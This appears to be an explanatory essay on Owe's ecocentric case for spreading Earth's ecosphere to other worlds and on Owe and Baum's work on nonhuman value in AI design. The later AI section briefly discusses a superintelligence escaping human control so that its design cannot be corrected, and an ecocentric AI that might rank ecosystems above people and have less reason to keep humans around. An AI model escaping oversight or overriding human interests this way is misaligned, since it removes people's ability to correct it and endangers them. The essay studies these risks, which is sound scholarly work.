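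These objections apply only partly to ecocentrism. An ecocentrist can agree that creating the animals might not be in their interest, because Owe claims that the ecosphere is valuable, not that a tadpole benefits from belonging to it. The problem of measurement does apply, because Owe gives the ecosphere the highest value without explaining how much suffering that value could outweigh. Fairness is also a problem, because the animals would suffer for a good that belongs to the ecosphere as a whole.

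The author also argues that evolution selects for suffering directly. Pain steers animals away from injury and predators, and some evidence suggests that punishment generally guides behavior better than reward. If so, pain should become common wherever animals evolve, even in ecosystems very unlike Earth's. However, an animal that has learned to avoid fire may seldom get burned. Buhler has replied to a similar point on the forum that animals would need reminders and that many painful situations are hard to avoid. That is plausible, but the usefulness of pain doesn't establish how much of their lives animals spend in pain.

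An error in an earlier evolutionary argument shows the risk of relying on theory here. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived what Ng called the Buddhist Premise, that under reasonable conditions suffering should exceed enjoyment for the average wild animal. Freitas-Groff (2019), in *How much do wild animals suffer*, explains that the derivation was mistaken. Freitas-Groff and Ng reworked the model and found that either suffering or enjoyment can be greater.

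The manuscript's author accepts that the same reasons also count against spreading wildlife into parts of Earth that have had little life so far, such as deserts, polar regions and dead zones in the sea. Many readers will dislike this conclusion. Restoring lost ecosystems might be different, but the author sets that question aside. An ecocentrist who thinks a flourishing reef is plainly better than a dead zone will take the conclusion as evidence that the argument leaves something out.

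### Which replies help Owe

According to the manuscript, Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, give some support to the view that pleasure outweighs suffering in the wild. The author considers this support weak and cites their conclusion in calling for far stronger evidence. Together with Ng's correction, this leaves the balance of pleasure and suffering unknown, which weakens any argument that new biospheres would be bad because they would contain more suffering than happiness. This uncertainty does little to weaken O'Brien's claim about duties to one's creations, or the view that nothing can compensate for some agony.

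Centauri Dreams replies more simply that all life involves suffering and people choose to live anyway. But people who make that choice have survived long enough to make it, unlike the 598 young frogs in the earlier example.

Owe discusses suffering only briefly, listing the need to minimize it in "Earth reproductions" as a challenge alongside collecting seeds and DNA, but proposing no method. Owe reasonably warns against judging wellbeing by human experience, since a crowded burrow that would distress a person may suit a mole. But without that standard, it is harder to be confident that the inhabitants of a new world are flourishing. And if sentience permeates much of nature, as Owe suspects, far more beings could be at risk than the objection assumes.

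Owe's preference for designed habitats is more helpful, because it answers much of the case against panspermia. People who send microbes to another star give up control over everything that follows, while those who build a habitat can choose its species, watch how the animals fare and change course, at least at the start. Habitat builders could begin with plants, fungi and insects, if they were satisfied that these don't suffer, and leave out animals that produce thousands of young that soon die.

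However, Owe also wants these worlds to be diverse and to evolve. A habitat without predators, parasites or surplus offspring would need constant management, and it would resemble the wild more as it developed more freely. Owe's requirement that a system meet the needs of all its parties roughly equally doesn't resolve this conflict. Most natural ecosystems fail the requirement if the parties are individual animals, because most of the young starve or die in other ways. If the parties are species, an ecosystem can meet the requirement even if nearly all its frogs die young.

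The builders would also have to care about wild animal suffering. Horta and Rozas (2024), in *Animals and Longtermism*, warn that indifference to animals' interests could help expand it. The manuscript's author likewise sees no evidence that a future society would try to solve the problem and manage to coordinate on it. Owe can reply that a society committed to ecocentrism would care more than most. But many people who love nature accept predation and starvation as part of it, so ecocentrism alone may not be enough.

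Sivula sketches another reply, without defending it, that a galaxy with life could be better as a whole even if it contained more suffering than happiness. Sivula thinks this will persuade only value pluralists, who recognize several basic values, and only those who give the existence of life a very high value. Owe is such a pluralist, so the reply is consistent with the chapter. But the result depends on how these values are weighted, and the chapter doesn't supply the weights. If an ecosphere is worth 100 units and the suffering in it subtracts 30, each world is worth 70 and a million are worth 70 million. If the suffering subtracts 130 instead, each world is worth −30 and a million are worth −30 million.

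Adding more worlds can even turn a gain into a loss. If each new world resembles the others, its value as an ecosphere might fall from 100 to 50 and then to 25, while the pain in each world still subtracts 30. The first two worlds would then add 70 and 20, but the third would be a loss of 5. An ecocentrist who accepted these numbers should stop at two worlds, unless the third could be made very different or much less painful. To justify Owe's enthusiasm for a great many Earths, the worlds would therefore need to be truly varied or contain less suffering, and preferably both.

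### Whether lifeless worlds deserve protection

Some critics would object to Owe's project even if no animal suffered. In a 1986 essay that Sivula quotes, Holmes Rolston wrote that "it is Earth chauvinism for Earthlings to value Earth and disvalue Jupiter", and compared this with people valuing themselves and disvaluing jumping spiders. Rolston thinks the spider has integrity as an organism and Jupiter has integrity as a place, and that both deserve respect as products of nature. A cosmocentrist could apply this argument to every planet Owe might want to terraform.

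Owe endorses efforts to extend environmental concern to space, including Mark Lupisella's cosmocentric ethic, but gives Earth's nature priority over nature in space when the two conflict. Owe holds that this general priority would stand even where alien life calls for special considerations.

Owe rejects favoritism toward humans, so a rule that favors Earth's nature looks like the same mistake on a larger scale if the reason is that it comes from Earth. When the other planet is lifeless, Owe can instead favor Earth's nature because it is alive. Sivula describes two thought experiments by Charles Cockell, in which people choose whether to create a living world or a lifeless one, and which of the two to destroy. Cockell expects most people to create the living one and destroy the lifeless one. Anyone who shares these preferences can value a forest above bare rock without favoring Earth. Rolston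 could still object that respect for Jupiter doesn't depend on how it compares with a living world.

The exception for alien life is less satisfactory. The ocean of a distant moon might hold an ecosystem as old, diverse and intricate as Earth's, and settlers might have to damage it to make room for Earth's species. That ecosystem would have every feature Owe values in Earth's ecosphere except a connection with Earth, and Owe holds that a thing's value doesn't depend on where it is. If the two ecosystems are equally valuable, favoring Earth's requires some reason beyond the general premise.

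Sivula discusses one candidate, originism, the view that sharing a common ancestry with us gives living things special moral importance. Owe might appeal to obligation instead. Parents have greater obligations to their own children than to other people's without thinking their own more valuable, and humans might similarly have greater obligations to the ecosphere that produced them. This is a respectable position, but people could use the same reasoning to favor other humans over the rest of nature. Owe could accept some of both kinds of partiality and still deny that either entitles anyone to kill a neighbor's child or destroy an alien reef. But then the priority rule should be much weaker where alien life is at stake, and Owe would need to specify how much weaker.

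People could avoid many of these conflicts. Sivula suggests equipping probes to look for signs of life and abort the mission if they find any, or choosing young planets where life hasn't had time to begin. Owe's built habitats would leave most planets alone, though the builders would need raw materials from somewhere. Existing policy also favors restraint. Likavčan (2025) notes in *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* that the UN, NASA and the international Committee on Space Research have pledged in their documents to protect extraterrestrial environments, mainly by keeping them free of biological contamination. Terraforming a planet would mean abandoning that aim there.

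Sivula's dissertation gives less weight to the value of lifeless environments than to the risks of suffering and of harming native life. An ecocentrist who ranks living systems above bare rock has reason to agree, so suffering is a more serious problem for Owe than the value of lifeless environments.

### What people may be able to do first

Nobody knows whether terraforming is possible. The manuscript's author counts DeBenedictis and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for Mars Terraforming Research*, among the advocates. Others consider success uncertain, including Forget and colleagues, in *Mars as a Planet B?*, a book chapter from about the same time, and Jakosky and Edwards, who in 2018 inventoried the carbon dioxide available on Mars for terraforming. These positions are not strongly opposed, because uncertainty about whether terraforming can work is a good reason to research it, though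 not to count on it as a refuge.

Seeding may be much easier. Centauri Dreams reports that Soryl and Sandberg consider a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores sufficient. One hardy species can survive a radiation dose equal to hundreds of millions of years of Earth's natural background. Soryl and Sandberg also suggest that genetic changes could make evolution on arrival about 1,000 times faster. Sivula points out that seeding probes could work on their own and wouldn't have to keep anyone alive, so directed panspermia could become feasible before large-scale settlement does.

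This order is inconvenient for Owe because seeding, the method people may master first, gives them the least control over suffering, and Owe already considers it a poor way to continue the ecosphere. The habitats that might keep suffering low will probably take much longer, because people must first learn to run a complete ecosystem away from Earth. A moratorium on seeding would deprive Owe of a cheap backup in case humanity dies out before it can build those habitats, but it wouldn't delay work on them.

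## Nonhuman value and the goals of advanced AI, 2021 to 2026

Owe says little about artificial intelligence in the chapter. She gives unaligned AI and nuclear war as examples of catastrophic risks that humans create. She also thinks a future with only one form of being, such as AI, would be poorer than a future with trillions of forms. A short note defines the alignment problem as ensuring that advanced AI does what people want "or otherwise is benevolent". Those two outcomes can differ greatly, because an AI that did exactly what people wanted would still treat a forest as timber if people wanted timber.

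Owe and Baum explore this difference in their joint papers. One is *Nonhuman value*, a 2022 survey they wrote with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. GCRI's summary of the survey lists space expansion and the goals of advanced AI among the issues where judgments about nonhumans could be the dominant consideration.

### Co-authors who disagree about nature

In their 2021 paper on sustainability, Owe and Baum acknowledge that they disagree about which nonhumans have intrinsic value, but they agree that some do, and on that basis they oppose AI designed to serve humans alone. Baum, who thinks only experience has intrinsic value, could want an AI to protect a cow for its own sake but not a marsh, whereas Owe would want it to protect both.

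GCRI deliberately hosted both views. In its statement on pluralism, it says it is important to consider a range of views on catastrophic risk and supports a pluralistic field. GCRI's page about Owe's chapter refers readers to this statement to explain how the chapter fits into the institute's work. Baum also commented on a draft. The notice that the views are Owe's alone doesn't necessarily suggest discomfort at GCRI, since Baum included a similar notice in a 2020 paper on AI.

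### What the 2021 surveys counted

Owe and Baum (2021), in *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, looked for work that valued nonhumans for their own sake. A text could fall short by denying that value or omitting it. They found some attention to nonhumans in 8 of the 84 sets of AI ethics principles that Jobin and colleagues had compiled, and in 5 of 45 projects to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a broad range of tasks.

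The figure for books is less clear. In 2023 Baum and Owe reported it as 8 of 34 chapters in AI ethics collections, or about 24 percent. But Owe (2021), summarizing the original paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, reports no attention to nonhumans in 38 of 44 chapters of one book and 13 of 17 in another. That leaves 10 of 61 chapters that give nonhumans some attention, or about 16 percent. In both books, any dedicated discussion of nonhumans concerned the moral status of AI itself rather than animals or ecosystems.

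For the sustainability paper, Owe and Baum ran two Google Scholar searches in September 2021, pairing "sustainability" with "artificial intelligence" and then with "AI". They took the first ten pages of each, 200 results in all, because later pages became repetitive and less relevant. Removing duplicates left 153 publications. They couldn't access 11 of these and judged another 60 irrelevant, which left 82.

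They classified each publication by what it valued for its own sake, over what period, and how much effort it called for. They usually read the abstract and introduction and skimmed the rest. Ten publications valued both humans and nonhumans, 56 valued only humans, and 16 were too ambiguous to classify. Even if all 16 were counted as valuing nonhumans, the total would be 26 of 82, less than a third.

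Some of the coding was generous. One publication counted as inclusive described computing that serves "human well-being and the protection of our planet", a goal someone could support purely for humanity's sake. An engineer writing about the power consumption of data centers, though, may see no reason to discuss intrinsic value. The counts are good evidence that people working on AI in 2021 mostly neglected nonhumans, but weaker evidence that they thought nonhumans didn't matter.

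### What happens if nobody can correct the design

Baum and Owe (2023), in *From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe*, explain why this neglect could be harmful. They welcome initiatives with names like "AI for people" for putting the public ahead of developers' private interests, but object that these initiatives consider only humans. Other species also have preferences, feel pleasure and pain, and can have lives worth living. Baum and Owe are confident that some nonhumans have intrinsic value, but leave open whether plants, ecosystems, lifeless places or future AI systems do.

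Some of the effects they describe are familiar. Training large neural networks uses energy and materials, which harms nonhumans, but AI can also help people deal with global warming. Machine learning systems might pick up biases against nonhumans, as they do against groups of people. Owe's summary cites research showing that English, the main language of AI design, is biased in favor of humans.

The stakes are highest with a runaway superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people that has escaped their control. Baum and Owe argue that the value of the outcome could depend heavily on whether the AI's design included the intrinsic value of nonhumans. People who neglect whales can later pass a law to protect them, but they might never be able to correct an omission in an AI they no longer control.

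This argument depends on the AI keeping the goals its designers gave it, even after they lose control of it. If it ended up with goals nobody chose, any concern for ecosystems in the design might disappear along with the concern for people. But Owe warns that even the best-designed AGI could be catastrophic for some nonhumans if it served only humans, or only other nonhumans. That warning applies whether or not people keep control, and it means that adding concern for animals to the design may not protect ecosystems.

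AI could also affect what people take to space. In the sustainability paper, Owe and Baum say that long-term AI could help with threats such as pandemics, become a threat itself, or serve as a tool for space expansion. Designing such an AI slowly would leave more time to decide what expansion should be for, but would delay its help with other dangers. They suggest reducing those dangers by other means to allow more time. They also mention a proposal for a moderately powerful "nanny" AI that would protect humanity while people reflect, though a badly designed one could cause a catastrophe.

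### Why an AI might need proxies

One way to give an AI human values is to have it observe what people do and infer what they care about. Baum and Owe doubt that this technique extends easily to nonhuman values. For example, a person's choice to buy the cheapest eggs reveals something about their budget but not what the hen would prefer. Baum and Owe add that behavior is a limited guide even to human values, and that nobody can observe people who don't exist yet.

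Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, examines the broader idea of an AI that follows the combined ethical views of society. Its designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. Baum's example is a robot that manages livestock. If it learned its values only from humans, it could continue the abuse found in factory farms, or worsen it by replacing farmhands who have some empathy. If it also learned from the animals, it might find ways to treat them better without reducing the food supply. In an extreme case, it might conclude that people should set the animals free.

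Designers can observe a cow's behavior or scan its brain, though interpreting the results requires large assumptions about what it is like to be a cow. For future people and nonsentient things such as marshes, which have no brains to scan, Baum suggests measurement by proxy, in which someone who is available describes the views that the absent party would have. Similarly, a voter who can't attend a meeting might ask a trusted friend to vote for them. Unlike a marsh, though, the voter can choose the friend and complain about the result.

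The AI's designers would have to choose the proxies, or choose who chooses them. Baum says they can't just "let the AI figure it out", because the AI would need some initial rule about whom to consult. He compares this with women's suffrage, which men voted to grant in the United States and elsewhere. For a salmon river, designers might appoint a fishing guide, a river ecologist or an animal advocate, and each could give a different account of the river's interests. Baum offers no rule for choosing among them, but thinks the problem is tractable because it resembles familiar questions about representation.

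People who wanted a particular result would also try to influence the choice. According to GCRI's summary of Baum's later paper *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, manipulators could even change society itself through fertility policy or genocide. Baum proposes using ethics to distinguish good influence from bad, and governance to act on that judgment. It may also be better to program an ethical view directly, such as maximizing the fitness of ecosystems, than to base an AI's ethics on society's combined views. Designers would then need no proxies for a river's opinions, but they would still have to decide what counts as a fit ecosystem.

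### One habitat under three goals

Suppose an AI must choose among three designs for a habitat in orbit. The first is a dense city with livestock farms, the second a managed garden with a few well-kept animals, and the third a wetland left largely to evolve. These invented scores out of 10 show how well each design serves three possible goals:

| Design | Human preferences | Animal welfare | Ecosystem flourishing |
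|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City with farms | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Managed garden | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Evolving wetland | 4 | 3 | 9 |

A different design scores highest on each goal. The wetland scores badly on animal welfare because most of its young frogs die early, a problem that critics of new biospheres point out. If all three goals count equally, the garden wins with 20 points, against 16 for the wetland and 12 for the city.

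The weights can change this result. If ecosystem flourishing counts three times as much as each of the other goals, the wetland beats the garden by 34 to 30, although it is the worst of the three for people. If human preferences count six times as much as each of the others, the city beats the garden by 57 to 55. Giving nonhumans some weight may therefore not change the outcome. *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a January 2026 paper about including animals in such guidelines, discusses what the philosopher Mary Midgley called relative dismissal, the view that animals matter in themselves but human claims nearly always override theirs.

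The score for human preferences also depends on how the AI measures them. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. An AI that watched this person drive would learn to go fast, but one that asked how people should drive would learn to save energy. Similarly, an AI that observed where future settlers lived and what they ate might give them the city, while a questionnaire might show that they wanted the garden.

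### Whether human preferences are enough

Baum's discussion of future generations suggests that an AI that served human preferences well might not reliably protect nature without separate instruction, even though many people care about nature. People commonly value future events less than present ones, so an AI that learned only from people alive today would probably give later generations little consideration. In 41 studies that Baum cites, the rate at which people discounted future gains and losses ranged from −6 percent to infinity, and at an infinite rate the future counts for nothing. Human concern for nonhumans could be just as unreliable, since people who say they love animals often buy meat from factory farms.

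Supporters of basing AI on human preferences could answer that the AI should follow what people would want after careful reflection. This is part of the idea behind coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a superintelligent AI work out what people would want if they were as smart as it is. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's ethics, citing the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that humans should stop having children. The example shows that reflection can lead to conclusions most people would reject, but not that it would make people care less about nature. It might make them care more, and proxies would still offer some protection if it didn't.

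A skeptic could also object that people disagree too much about nonhuman value to build it into a machine. In their papers, Owe and Baum ask only for agreement that some nonhumans matter, which is enough for a statement of principles. They propose a statement that would make the main aim of AI the flourishing of "all sentient life and the natural environment". Both can endorse this, but an AI choosing between the garden and the wetland would need a rule for whether sentient life or the natural environment takes priority. According to GCRI's summary, the 2021 paper on nonhumans sets aside how much consideration they should receive relative to humans. In his 2020 paper, Baum partly answers the skeptic's objection by arguing that leaving nonhumans out is also an ethical decision and that designers can't avoid making one.

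The papers offer less on the danger of an AI that ranks ecosystems above people. Owe and Baum accept that there can be good reasons to value a human more than a spider, since a human can have a longer and richer life. But they don't propose a limit on what an AI may do to people for the sake of other species. Owe's ecocentrism includes human flourishing, so it doesn't permit sacrificing people casually. It also gives humans a special role as the only species able to carry life to other worlds. But a sufficiently capable AI could do that itself, and an ecocentric AI would then have one less reason to keep humans around. Designers who adopted Owe's ethics would therefore need firm protections for people that don't depend on how useful people are to the ecosphere.

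### Attention to animals by 2026

Some of this neglect has persisted. Giersberg (2026), in *Seen but overlooked*, finds that although animal ethicists increasingly regard animals as stakeholders, AI ethics and practical discussions about responsible AI still largely overlook them as individuals with moral relevance. Giersberg wants people to represent animals' perspectives and interests explicitly, drawing on applied ethics, agricultural and biological science, and practical experience. That would also help with the choice of proxies, who should know about the animals they represent.

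*AI Ethics Guidelines* goes beyond representation and argues that developers, regulators and users have some duties to protect and even benefit sentient animals. These duties fit Baum's ethics better than Owe's, because a developer could fulfill all of them and still build an AI that gave the last patch of a rare moss no weight for its own sake.
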